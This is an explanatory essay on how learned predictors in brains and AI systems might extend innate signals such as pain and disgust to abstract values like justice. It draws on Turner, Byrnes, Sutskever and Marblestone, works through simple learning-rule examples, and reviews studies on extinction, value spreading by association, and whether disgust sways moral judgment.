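# How Learned Evaluators Extrapolate to Abstract States That Innate Signals Never Labeled

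## Why is it puzzling that people value justice or a stranger far away?

People are born with reactions to particular things, such as pain, sweetness and sudden noise. They grow up to care about many things that no sense organ detects, and how the early reactions lead to these later concerns is an open problem in neuroscience, psychology and AI research. An accountant might take a one-third pay cut to work for a charity that fights wrongful convictions in a country she has never visited. She learns about the injustice from text on a screen and a colleague's voice on the phone. Her taste receptors respond to sugar, but no cell in her eyes, ears or skin responds to injustice, and the prisoners are unlikely ever to thank her in person. She still cares more about helping them than about the money, and it is also puzzling that an animal would want money.

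### Signals, labels and evaluators

An innate signal is a reaction or reward that genetically specified circuits produce without learning, such as pain, a flinch or pleasure at sweetness. These signals need concrete input, like the growing image of an approaching object, which a wrongful conviction does not produce. The superior colliculus is a small visual structure on top of the brainstem that works separately from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion* (Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that in humans it encodes looming, the growth of an object's image as the object comes closer. Looming representations also predicted defensive blinking in infants and the emotions that adults reported.

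An innate signal can also act as a label, meaning the correct answer that trains a predictor. When someone burns their fingers, the pain labels the glowing hotplate that came just before. A learned evaluator is any trained predictor, in a brain or a machine, that scores a situation or a thought. A brain's world model is the learned store of concepts and expectations from which it builds thoughts. The accountant's picture of the prisoners is an abstract state, because the situation exists only in her thoughts and no innate detector can recognize it. It is also out of distribution for an evaluator that learned from burns and sweets, meaning that it is unlike the evaluator's training data.

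Artificial systems contain evaluators too. A reward model is a network that learns from human or machine judgments, such as a rater's choice of the better of two chatbot answers, to score an AI system's outputs. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A value head, or critic, is the part of a reinforcement learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) that predicts how much reward will follow from a state. In a chess program, it estimates from a mid-game position who will win.

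### Turner's argument

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution could not have directly built in a concern for justice. Turner starts with the same problem in engineering. Suppose a company wants an AI that values trees. The trained system will have some internal concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will encode it, so nobody can write code in advance that reads the number of trees from those parts and gives reward to match.

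The genome has the same limitation as the engineer. A hardwired circuit can respond only to signals that arrive at a place fixed in advance. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in such a place, and Turner does not object to an innate detector for cute faces that takes its input from them. But the brain learns concepts as part of its world model, which is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections. Which neurons come to represent death depends on the person's life. Even the broad region that handles language varies between people. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death.

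Turner argues that learned concepts do not settle in the same relative positions in everyone. In people blind from birth, functional areas develop so differently that a circuit checking the usual spot for "person" would check the wrong one. If concern for others depended on that circuit, blind people would lack that concern, and they do not. This is the most persuasive step in the argument because it rests on an observation about people rather than a hunch about genomes, but it rules out only circuits that find a concept by its location.

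Turner lists other thoughts that the genome should be unable to detect, including thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and who has higher status. Justice is not on the list, and the nearest entry is a detector for being scammed that would trigger a wish to punish. But the argument applies more strongly to justice than to most of the entries, because a family at least has faces, voices and smells that a crude detector might catch. In Turner's view, the genome hardcodes fairly simple things, such as the layout of the learning system, its learning rules and some rewards tied to the senses, and human values develop from these.

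The title's "inaccessible" overstates Turner's confidence. Turner first put the probability that evolution had found a workaround for thoughts about other people at less than 4%, raised the figure for "several interesting mental events" to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and cut it to 3% in August 2022. Turner raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. This suggested that a genome might be able to steer concepts toward rough locations in the brain, though Turner added that nobody knows whether it does.

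Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar difficulty in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to November 25. Sutskever said that evolution could easily make people like good-smelling food, because smell is chemical and the genome can connect the smell sensor to the neurons that release dopamine. But no sensor detects whether a person is in good standing with others. A large part of the brain has to work that out, and Sutskever knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people want the result. He considered whether evolution could have tied the desire to a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who have half their brain surgically removed still end up with all the usual regions in the remaining hemisphere.

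Sutskever and Turner agree that it is hard to explain how social desires could be built in, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sutskever feels strongly that these desires are built in, so he regards the mechanism as a mystery. Turner takes the lack of a plausible mechanism as a reason to doubt that they are built in, at least as circuits that detect the relevant thoughts.

### Picking out a concept by examples

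The best objection to Turner came from a commenter on the post. If the genome encoded ten compressed pictures of trees, a simple procedure could run through the mature brain's neurons and connect an innate circuit to whichever one responded most strongly to the pictures. The genome wouldn't need to specify that neuron's location. Death could work the same way, through several rough clues taken together: it follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and those it happens to can no longer do anything. The clues only have to indicate the concept roughly, because the learned world model already contains it.

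This does defeat the claim that the genome has no route at all to a learned concept. But look at what the procedure computes. Write hᵢ(x) for the activity of neuron i when the brain takes in x, and x₁ to x₁₀ for the stored examples. The search picks the neuron i with the largest total Σₖ hᵢ(xₖ), which is a very small act of fitting a predictor to data. As it stands it is also a poor one, since a neuron that fires at everything would win, so the procedure needs counterexamples as well. An innate signal s provides both kinds, because it fires at some moments and is silent at most others. Replace the single neuron with a weighted sum of many, w·h(x), and the task becomes to choose the weights w that make

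Σₜ (s(xₜ) − w·h(xₜ))²

as small as possible over the moments t of a life. That is an ordinary learned evaluator with innate signals for labels. "Specify it by examples" and "train a predictor" come to the same thing.

A collaborator of Turner's accepted the easy cases, agreeing in the comments that the genome can influence concepts through its access to the senses, and gave imprinting as an example. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience and AI safety researcher, works through that example in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025). In his account, a crude innate image processor in geese flags anything roughly mother-like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Each flag trains a predictor to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing. Then training stops, and the gosling follows that object from then on, even if it was a boot or a box. Byrnes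 offers this as a plausible design and says he has not read the imprinting literature closely enough to know whether it is right.

The disagreement is therefore about how abstract a concept can be before innate detectors can no longer label it. A crude detector can label a mother goose because she is visible. Turner thought that schemes for labeling deeper abstractions resemble the many alignment ideas that sound workable until someone tries them, and the collaborator expected such tricks to fail quickly as concepts get further from the senses. The commenter thought a good share of them would work in the range of cases that mattered to human ancestors.

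Byrnes argues that any answer must explain how a learned, abstract pattern gets connected to an innate reaction. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics which implies that she thinks you are stupid. The insult exists in your brain as a pattern across learned concepts of Rita, politics and conversation, yet it stings. If the genome wires those neurons to the sting, a theory must also explain how the genome could specify which neurons to wire, and if learning makes the connection, it must explain what signal marks the connection as correct. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after an older question in cognitive science about how symbols get connected to the things they stand for. He writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that it had stumped him since 2019, and in a 2026 paper he includes the sense of justice among the things that innate social reactions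 eventually produce. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he said that at the time he had no good answer to what kind of reward function would lead to a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge, and that he expected the true one to be far more convoluted than anything in the literature.

### Possible answers

At least five explanations are on offer for the accountant, and they can be true together.

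Learned predictors might extend innate reactions to abstract thoughts. Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, gave this reply to Sutskever when Patel interviewed him in December 2025 for *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He credits the idea to Byrnes. His example is the embarrassment he would feel if the AI scientist Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. Evolution could not have built in a reaction to LeCun specifically, but a predictor of innate shame that takes learned concepts as its input can come to respond to him. Marblestone called the theory very speculative, and his Asterisk essay, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, describes it as "far from validated in its details."

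An earlier version of this answer distinguishes reward from value, which is a prediction of reward. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggested that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which people previously received rewards, so that people come to value those situations for their own sake. As support, the paper cites a program that learned to play Atari games, whose network formed similar internal representations of screens that looked different but had similar expected reward. This shows that such grouping can happen in a network trained to maximize a single score, but not that it happens in a brain. The paper also borrows an example from emotion research. If people could one day clone themselves, a man who wanted that ability and believed he had lost it would be sad, even though neither he nor any ancestor had ever experienced such a loss.

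A second possibility is that abstract thoughts set off the old bodily circuits themselves. A critical reviewer of Turner's post points out that animals had elaborate machinery for hunger, fear and mating before they had a cortex. The cortex then learned partly by predicting signals from inside the body, so its concepts were tied to that machinery from the start. The reviewer notes that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, then asked whether anyone knows that the link extends to abstract concepts. If the value comes from bodily responses, a treatment that calms the stomach should soften moral judgments, which we wouldn't expect if the value came from a predictor that bypasses the body.

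Social teaching seems the most obvious explanation, and it probably does account for much of the content of the accountant's values. Her parents, teachers and friends told her that punishing the innocent is wrong, and they approved when she said so too. But teaching works only on someone who cares what others think, and Byrnes argues that this wish to be liked and admired is innate. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his life. If he is right, teaching explains which causes people take up but doesn't answer Sutskever's question.

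People may instead imagine an outcome and react to what they imagine. One of Turner's defenders said he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal. No ancestor faced that danger and no child is warned about it, but he can imagine life with such an arm and see that it is bad by standards he already has. Fear of death could arise in the same way. So could the accountant's distress at a stranger's imprisonment, if she pictures the cell. It is less clear what she would picture if the injustice were a tax rule.

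Finally, more may be innate than Turner allows, as *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behavior genetics, contends. A reply to it argues that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code to describe and an adult's desires millions or billions, since the genome has about 25,000 genes and the brain some 100 trillion synapses. That limits how much can be innate, but a few thousand lines could still include something about fairness. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, the regions that house most innate reactions. So the innate part is intricate, though cell types alone cannot show whether any of it responds to a concept. Children's development is a more direct test. Another reply to Turner's post argued that if an aversion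 to death were hardwired, children should acquire it as soon as they grasp what death is, whereas adults often have to tell them that it is bad and that the dead are not just asleep. The equivalent test for justice would be how early, and how uniformly across cultures, children object when someone else gets the smaller share.

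## How can a predictor trained on flinches and tastes score a thought?

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how learned predictors could carry innate reactions over to abstract thoughts. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out with random connections and learns during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits. It does its own crude sensory processing, including in the superior colliculus, and triggers innate reactions such as flinching, salivating and gagging.

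Byrnes calls the predictors that link the two parts Thought Assessors. Each one is a learned evaluator that predicts a single innate signal from whatever thought the world model currently holds. There may be hundreds of them, including one for tears, one for goosebumps, and one for the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The one that matters most for decisions predicts valence, Byrnes's term for how good or bad a thought is overall.

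In Byrnes's model, a thought activates features of the world model, and each Thought Assessor converts the active features into a number. The Steering Subsystem combines these numbers with what it senses directly, such as pain or hunger, and produces a reaction, such as a faster heartbeat or a change in the thought's valence. A thought with very negative valence is replaced by another. If the situation then triggers a real innate signal, that signal acts as the label, and the Thought Assessor's connections change so that the same thought will produce a better prediction next time. Byrnes gives the example that people can cry on purpose by picturing kittens shivering in cold rain. This works because the predictor of crying takes input from the neurons that represent the kittens, even though those neurons are part of an ordinary understanding of animals and weather.

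### The word "spider"

Patel asked Marblestone why people react to hearing that there is a spider on their back, when no innate circuit labeled that sentence. Marblestone's explanation begins with a small, dark, fast insect skittering toward the body. The superior colliculus detects it, and neurons in the hypothalamus trigger a flinch. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from whatever was happening up to a few seconds earlier. The flinch circuit can use only the simple features that the colliculus supplies, but the predictor takes its input from the world model. There, the sight of the insect also activates neurons that represent the concept of a spider and the word for it, so those neurons become part of the predictor. When a sentence, a book or a cobwebbed cellar later activates them, the person shudders even though no insect is present.

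Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes this learning as selection among inputs. A Thought Assessor starts with connections from many neurons, keeps those that improve its predictions and weakens the rest. How far a reaction spreads therefore depends on how the world model represents concepts. If "spider" and "crab" share many neurons, fear of spiders will extend partly to crabs, whether or not that is useful.

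### Sour milk and the corrupt judge

The weighted sum w·h(x) described earlier can learn this way, one event at a time, if each error corrects the weights w. Here x stands directly for the activity of the world model's features:

V(x) = w·x

Δw = α(label − V(x))x

V is the predicted signal and Δw is the change in the weights after the label arrives. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one event corrects the weights. Inactive features have x = 0, so their weights stay the same. Byrnes does not commit to a rule this simple, and the brain's is surely messier, but this one can show where an abstract value could come from and what might happen to it afterward.

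Suppose a girl tastes sour milk for the first time, and her predictor's weights are all zero. The taste sets the features "spoiled" and "on the tongue" to 1. Her predictor outputs 0, but her innate disgust signal gives a label of 1. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, each feature's weight rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.5, so at the next mouthful her predictor correctly outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Years later she reads about a judge who takes bribes. The story activates "spoiled" at 0.4, because her concept of corruption overlaps with her concept of rot, and it leaves "on the tongue" at 0. The predictor outputs 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. She feels faintly disgusted, even though no innate detector responds to bribery and nobody told her that the judge was disgusting.

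Whether she still feels that way after ten more articles depends on what the brain uses as the label. Reading about the judge leaves no foul taste in her mouth, so if each such thought counts as a trial with label 0, the weight on "spoiled" changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) × 0.4 = −0.04 and the score drops to 0.184. Each further thought multiplies the score by 1 − α(0.4)² = 0.92, which leaves about 0.09 after ten. If learning pauses while she is only thinking, the score stays at 0.2. It also stays at 0.2 if the brain uses the prediction itself as the label, because the error is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

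After ten thoughts about the judge, training on label 0 has also lowered the weight on "spoiled" to 0.22, so she now predicts disgust of only 0.72 at the next mouthful of sour milk. An animal would be worse off if thinking about something loosely related weakened its defenses against bad food, so there is reason to expect brains to restrict this kind of learning.

Even so, repeated labels of 0 would not necessarily remove her disgust at the judge. Suppose she also drinks fresh milk, with "on the tongue" = 1, "spoiled" = 0 and label 0. No pair of weights fits sour milk, fresh milk and the judge exactly. If all three are equally common, the least-squares fit gives weights of about 0.76 for "spoiled" and 0.12 for "on the tongue", and the judge scores 0.30, which is higher than at the start. With ten thoughts about the judge for every mouthful of each milk, his score settles near 0.10. Some disgust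 remains because a weighted sum of these two features cannot represent "spoiled and on the tongue". A world model with a separate feature for bad food in the mouth would let the predictor give the judge a score of 0.

### Labels that come late

An innate signal often arrives well after the thought that should have predicted it. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, handles the delay by using the next prediction as a stand-in:

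δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

Δw = αδx

Here x is the current thought, x′ is the next one, r is any reward that arrives in between, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later outcomes. If the smell of the carton regularly precedes the taste, the smell also comes to predict disgust.

Byrnes thinks the brain does something slightly different. The standard rule adds the reward to the next prediction, but in his model the Steering Subsystem switches between them:

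label = s (override mode)

label = V(x′) (defer-to-predictor mode)

In override mode, an innate circuit has real information, and its signal s becomes the label. In defer-to-predictor mode, it has none, so it returns the prediction as if it were correct. Byrnes gives the example of walking upstairs to fetch a sweater. For thirty seconds he gets no warmth, and only the positive prediction keeps him climbing. Then the sweater's warmth provides a real label. One trip can be enough for learning because the idea of getting the sweater stays active throughout the climb. He prefers switching between modes to summing the signal over time because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterward as one that hurts for twenty.

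Defer-to-predictor mode lets a value last with no outside support. While the woman keeps the judge in mind, V(x′) equals V(x) and the error is zero. A score of 0.6 would last just as well, because no innate signal corrects it. But if her mind turns to a lunch that scores 0 for disgust, 0 becomes the label for the judge, and with γ = 1 his score falls by the same 8% as before. Byrnes raises a similar problem about someone whose phone alarm reminds them of an appointment during math homework. Their feelings about the appointment are no evidence about whether taking a square root was a good idea. He suggests that the learning rate briefly drops to zero when attention jumps like this. So in his model, self-labeling alone would not preserve abstract values, which last mainly because learning pauses.

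### When the predictor learns

Byrnes also uses pauses in learning to explain why people learn the right fears. Imagine that a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. A predictor that learned from whatever was in mind would learn to associate the jitters with Swift. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the innate spider detector also forces attention onto what the person sees, and the predictor learns only while attention is there. When the person later imagines or remembers a spider, the predictor still produces a score, but its weights stay fixed. Innate cues thus control when the predictor learns. A wrongful conviction in another country sets off no such cue, so a person could think about it for decades without the predictor learning from those thoughts.

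Experiments on fear suggest that the pause is not complete. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* (Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 28 students were given mild shocks along with two letters of the alphabet, then repeatedly imagined one of the letters without a shock. When both letters reappeared on a screen, the imagined one produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a frontal region that helps to quiet fear. The same pattern follows ordinary extinction, in which a fear fades because the cue keeps appearing without the shock. Imagined exposure can work without mental images. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* reports that it reduced fear in people with aphantasia, who form few or no mental images, as it did in others, though the fear returned in all groups in a later phase.

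These thoughts seem to have worked as trials with label 0. Byrnes's model can partly accommodate that, because the Steering Subsystem also issues an override when a reaction has gone on for a long time without consequence. He applies this to a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a high school student stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about fifteen minutes until the fear suddenly disappeared for good. An imagined letter might trigger the same kind of override. But the predictor can learn from the override only if its learning rate during imagination is above zero, which contradicts the strict version of the pause. The students had also just received shocks and had reason to expect more, so their thoughts may have trained the predictor more than an evening of reading about a judge would.

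Fear may also be the wrong guide to how long other values last. In behavioral tests, Zeng, Lv and Zheng (2021) found that learned disgust is harder to extinguish than learned fear (*Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?*). *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust* cites several earlier experiments in which learned disgust barely responded to extinction. Likes and dislikes can also persist. According to *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, many studies that paired a cue with something pleasant or unpleasant, then showed people the cue on its own, found little or no change in how much they liked it. Disgust at a judge is more like these reactions than like fear of a shock, so the 8% decay is probably too fast for it.

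### Phobias as the cost

A predictor that learns only in certain conditions can also keep its mistakes. Someone who is afraid of spiders leaves the room, so the predictor never receives the label of 0 that a harmless spider would have provided. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested for this problem using money. People drew colored balls from two bags with identical contents, but the first sixteen draws were arranged to make one bag look better. No lasting bias appeared when the balls brought either a gain or nothing, but when they brought either a loss or nothing, people kept favoring the bag that had looked safer and misjudged the odds. They could have found out that the bags were the same only by continuing to draw from the one that seemed worse.

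Looking away may be enough to produce the same effect. *Examining disgust learning through category conditioning* found that learned disgust survived the extinction phase and that people averted their eyes from the cues. The study suggests that this may have kept them from learning that the cues were now harmless. *Long-term disgust habituation with limited generalisation in care home workers* reports that care home workers, who cannot avoid bodily waste so easily, do become less disgusted by it over the long term, but that the decline carries over only in part to other disgusting things. The learning rule gives a similar result, since a label of 0 changes only the weights of the features that are active at the time.

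### Value that spreads by association

The judge acquired some disgust value because he shared a feature with sour milk, but value can also spread between things whose only connection is that they once appeared together. In the standard test, sensory preconditioning, item A repeatedly appears just before item B, then B alone is paired with a reward, and finally people choose between A and an equally familiar item with no link to reward. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, scanned people's brains during such a test and found that pairing B with money reactivated memories of A. People then tended to choose A, though it had never earned them anything, and activity in the hippocampus, a structure central to memory, predicted how strong this preference was.

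*Memory guidance of value-based decision making at an abstract level of representation* (Liashenko, Dizaji and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with computer-generated faces and 30 volunteers. The volunteers' preference score was 74% for rewarded faces and 65% for faces linked to them, where 50% is chance. The score was still 63% when the linked faces appeared from an angle the volunteers had never seen, so the value had attached to a person rather than a particular picture. The volunteers could not reliably tell which faces had been paired. In contrast, *One Link to Link Them All* (Arunkumar, Rothermund and Giesen, 2024) found that a learned response carried over to a linked item mainly in people who were aware of the links, so awareness seems to matter in some versions of the task but not in others.

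The learning rule allows two routes from B to A. Seeing B during the reward phase might bring A to mind, so that A's features gain weight, or seeing A at the moment of choice might bring B to mind, so that B's features contribute to the score. *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences* (Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy, 2025) found that people use both. The researchers scanned 39 people and used brain activity to detect when someone looking at one image was recalling the image linked to it. Recall during the reward phase was more common and led to more accurate choices later. When several A items competed for a link to the same B, people relied more on recall at the moment of choice.

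In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) used sounds as A and B and sugar pellets as the reward. Rats went to the food port when they heard A, so they had made the inference. But they would not press a lever just to hear A, although they pressed one to hear B. A second group learned that B signaled sugar before A was ever paired with B, and those rats did press a lever for A. The temporal-difference rule predicts this difference. In the original order, V(B) was still zero when A was paired with B, so there was no value to pass back to A. In the reversed order, V(B) was already positive. Liashenko and colleagues found something similar in people, who chose the linked faces without liking them any more than before. Sensory preconditioning therefore shows that expectations of reward spread easily, but expecting a reward from something is less than caring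 about it for its own sake. The reversed order comes closer to producing that kind of caring, and it requires B to have value already when A is linked to it.

Memory can even reverse the direction of the spread. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, people chose between paintings and later learned which of their choices paid. Afterward they preferred rejected paintings whose chosen partner had paid nothing. The effect appeared in all five data sets, the largest with 235 people. If value only spread between associated items, a rejected painting would have gained value when its partner paid. The world model must also have stored that one painting was the alternative to the other.

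### Which parts of the anatomy are guesses

Byrnes calls the division into two subsystems and the existence of the predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He is a little less sure of the role of attention and learning rates, and much more tentative about where these parts are in the brain. He thinks the predictors for bodily reactions are small clusters of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, each with its own genetically fixed teaching signal. That signal probably arrives as dopamine, but he does not know whether it carries the correct answer or only the error. He suspects that acetylcholine, another signaling chemical, helps switch learning on and off.

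Some of this has independent support. *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction* describes pathways that bring pain signals into the same zones of the amygdala as the cues that predict pain, as a predictor requires. *The Human Centromedial Amygdala Contributes to Negative Prediction Error Signaling* studied 38 people and found that one part of the amygdala became active when they expected a pleasant or unpleasant taste and got a neutral result. Many researchers think that the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region, sends the amygdala the error signal that drives extinction. *Cerebellar modulation of memory encoding in the periaqueductal grey and fear behaviour* found rat neurons there whose responses shrank as extinction went on, as an error signal should. But when a delay separated the cue from the shock, the responses did not shift to when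 the shock was due.

The closest known match to a bank of separate predictors is in fruit flies. According to the Asterisk essay, flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. In mammals the role of dopamine is harder to pin down. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes artificially triggering bursts of dopamine in rats as they learned that one sound followed another. The rats still would not work to hear the first sound, so a burst of dopamine does not simply add value to whatever the animal is perceiving. This counts against the simplest version of a dopamine teaching signal for valence, though Byrnes's clusters for bodily reactions might use different dopamine neurons.

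### Can a scorecard single out deception?

Each Thought Assessor reduces a thought to one number, so even several hundred of them give the Steering Subsystem far less information than the thought contains. Suppose W is the matrix of weights, with one row for each of k assessors and one column for each of n features, where k is much smaller than n. Two thoughts get the same scores whenever the difference d between them satisfies Wd = 0. Lying to a friend, bluffing at poker and planning a surprise party might all produce mild arousal, thoughts of another person and some anticipated pleasure, and an innate circuit that receives only those scores cannot treat the lie differently. Evolution could not easily have added an assessor for deception either, because an innate signal would have to train it, and Turner's argument also applies to that signal.

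The objection is right about what the genome can specify, but a person could still learn to dislike deception in particular. The valence predictor has access to the full thought, including the feature for deceiving someone, and a few painful episodes could give that feature a strong negative weight. Innate circuits can also get more information from the scores by combining them. Byrnes thinks that laughter comes from a circuit that responds to slight danger together with good evidence of safety, and his account of compassion, which he calls Sympathy Reward, relies on similar combinations. Evolution may also have favored honesty indirectly, by rewarding something easier to detect, such as friendly cooperation. But what a person ends up disliking depends on which moments get labels. If adults shame a child only for the lies they discover, the child could learn to dislike either lying or getting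 caught.

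## Does the brain use its disgust and pain circuits to judge wrongs and rejection?

The girl who learned disgust from sour milk grew up to find a corrupt judge faintly disgusting. If real moral disgust starts in a similar way, it should share something physical with the reaction to bad food, and psychologists have looked for this overlap for more than twenty years. Many of them have worked with a bolder idea, the reuse hypothesis, which is that people condemn wrongs with circuits that evolved to reject toxins and disease, and feel rejection with circuits that evolved to register injury.

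If the brain uses its disgust and pain circuits to judge wrongs and rejection, bad tastes and bad behavior should activate the same muscles and brain regions. A foul drink or an anti-nausea pill should shift people's moral judgments, and someone who has never felt pain should have trouble with any judgment that depends on pain.

Bad tastes and bad behavior could activate the same muscles even if a foul drink had no effect on judgment. Suppose that a person's condemnation of an act x is

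J(x) = c(x) + b·s

where c(x) is what they think of the act, s is how sick they feel and b is how much that feeling counts. The reuse hypothesis in its strong form requires b to be well above zero, but Byrnes's theory does not. His disgust predictor scores the features of a thought, and a bad smell in the room does not change those. At most the smell, which the Steering Subsystem senses directly, would make every thought a little less pleasant.

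### A wrinkled nose at an unfair offer

*A bad taste in your mouth* (Yong, 2009) describes experiments in which Hanah Chapman and colleagues at the University of Toronto recorded electrical activity in a muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose. In 27 volunteers, the muscle contracted more at bitter, salty and sour drinks than at sweet or flavorless ones. Photographs of feces, wounds and maggots had the same effect, but sad photographs did not. Then 16 volunteers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The muscle tended to contract more as the offers became stingier. After each round, the players also rated how well photographs of seven facial expressions matched their feelings. They rated disgusted faces as the best match after unfair offers, and muscle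 activity rose with their ratings of disgust but not of anger.

An offer of one dollar out of ten contains nothing physically disgusting, so the players' response to it is a good candidate for an innate reaction that has spread to something abstract. But they responded in almost the same way when a computer made the offer, and a computer does not intend to cheat anyone. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported another reservation from the disgust researcher Paul Rozin and colleagues. The shared facial movement might mean that unfairness and toxins cause the same disgust, or only that two different reactions use some of the same muscles. Landy and Goodwin (2015) point out in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that some researchers also suspect people wrinkle their noses deliberately to signal disapproval.

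Other experiments use stories about wrongdoing, many of which are also about filth. In *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) scanned 22 people and found that physical and moral disgust activated overlapping brain regions. They traced the overlap to disgusting details in the stories rather than to the moral violations.

*Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors* (Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti, 2025) reviewed 44 papers and came to a similar conclusion. Purity violations, such as breaking sexual taboos or otherwise defiling the body, generally slowed the heart, as the sight of something contaminated does. Wrongs that made people angry generally sped it up. In one purity story from this field, a man searches through trash for women's discarded underwear, and a predictor that responds to the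 trash hardly has to extrapolate.

The review also contains some evidence for a wider link. In three experiments, people ate less after a film, a writing task or a radio story about a moral violation, although the experiments did not control for anger. The facial response may depend partly on culture, since one study found no increased activity in the nose-wrinkling muscle among people from Hong Kong.

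### Bitter drinks and ginger pills

Muscle recordings cannot show whether disgust affects moral judgment, so experimenters have tried inducing disgust from an unrelated source. In the earliest published study, volunteers learned under hypnosis to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". They then judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story describing it contained their word. Later studies used a novelty fart spray, a filthy desk and a toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*.

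Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, 19 of them unpublished. Disgust made judgments harsher by d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. That explains 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that studies finding little or no effect were less likely to be published.

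The correction for this bias assumes that small studies give scattered results, with about as many below the average as above it. Too many of the small published studies fell above it, so Landy and Goodwin's method added ten hypothetical studies to restore the balance, which lowered the average to −0.01. The method also assumes that the imbalance arose because failed studies were missing. That is hard to verify, but the real unpublished studies also suggest that the published results are too high. Even 0.11 may overstate the effect of disgust, because someone who has to fill in a questionnaire at a greasy desk might be angry with the experimenter and judge the people in the stories more harshly as a result.

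Foul tastes and smells produced the largest effects in the meta-analysis, and the largest of those came from a 2011 experiment with a bitter herbal drink. Among 54 people, the drink led to harsher moral judgments than water did (d = 1.09). *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reports eleven replications with 1,137 people in the United States and Europe. Participants judged the same six stories, including one about a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes. They rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But the stories' average wrongness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after a sweet drink.

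One weakness of these replications is that each person's six ratings agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability of only about 0.5, and such noise shrinks d. Scores typically varied by about 14 points between people, so the gap between the bitter drink and water is roughly d = 0.12. Adjusting for the noise raises it to 0.12/√0.5 ≈ 0.17, still far below 1.09. Disgust also cannot explain why the sweet drink had a slightly larger effect than the bitter one.

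An unrelated drink may be a poor test in any case, because people know why their mouths taste bad and can discount the feeling. Tracy and colleagues (2019), in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, tried instead to remove the disgust that the scenarios themselves caused. They gave people ginger, which suppresses nausea, to see whether it would soften their moral judgments. IFLScience's *Ginger has a surprising effect on the way you make decisions* reports that the studies were double-blind and that the first had 242 participants. In that study, ginger made things like bodily fluids seem less disgusting. In two others, it softened judgments of purity violations. In a fourth, people who are very aware of their bodies judged more harshly than others, but not after taking ginger. The scenarios included drinking water from an unused toilet bowl. As the researchers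 had predicted, ginger made a difference only for purity violations of moderate severity.

So b may be above zero when the act itself causes nausea, and close to zero when the nausea has another source. The ginger result needs independent replication, particularly because the effect took a different form in one of the three moral studies. It also gives no reason to think that ginger would make people more lenient toward a corrupt judge.

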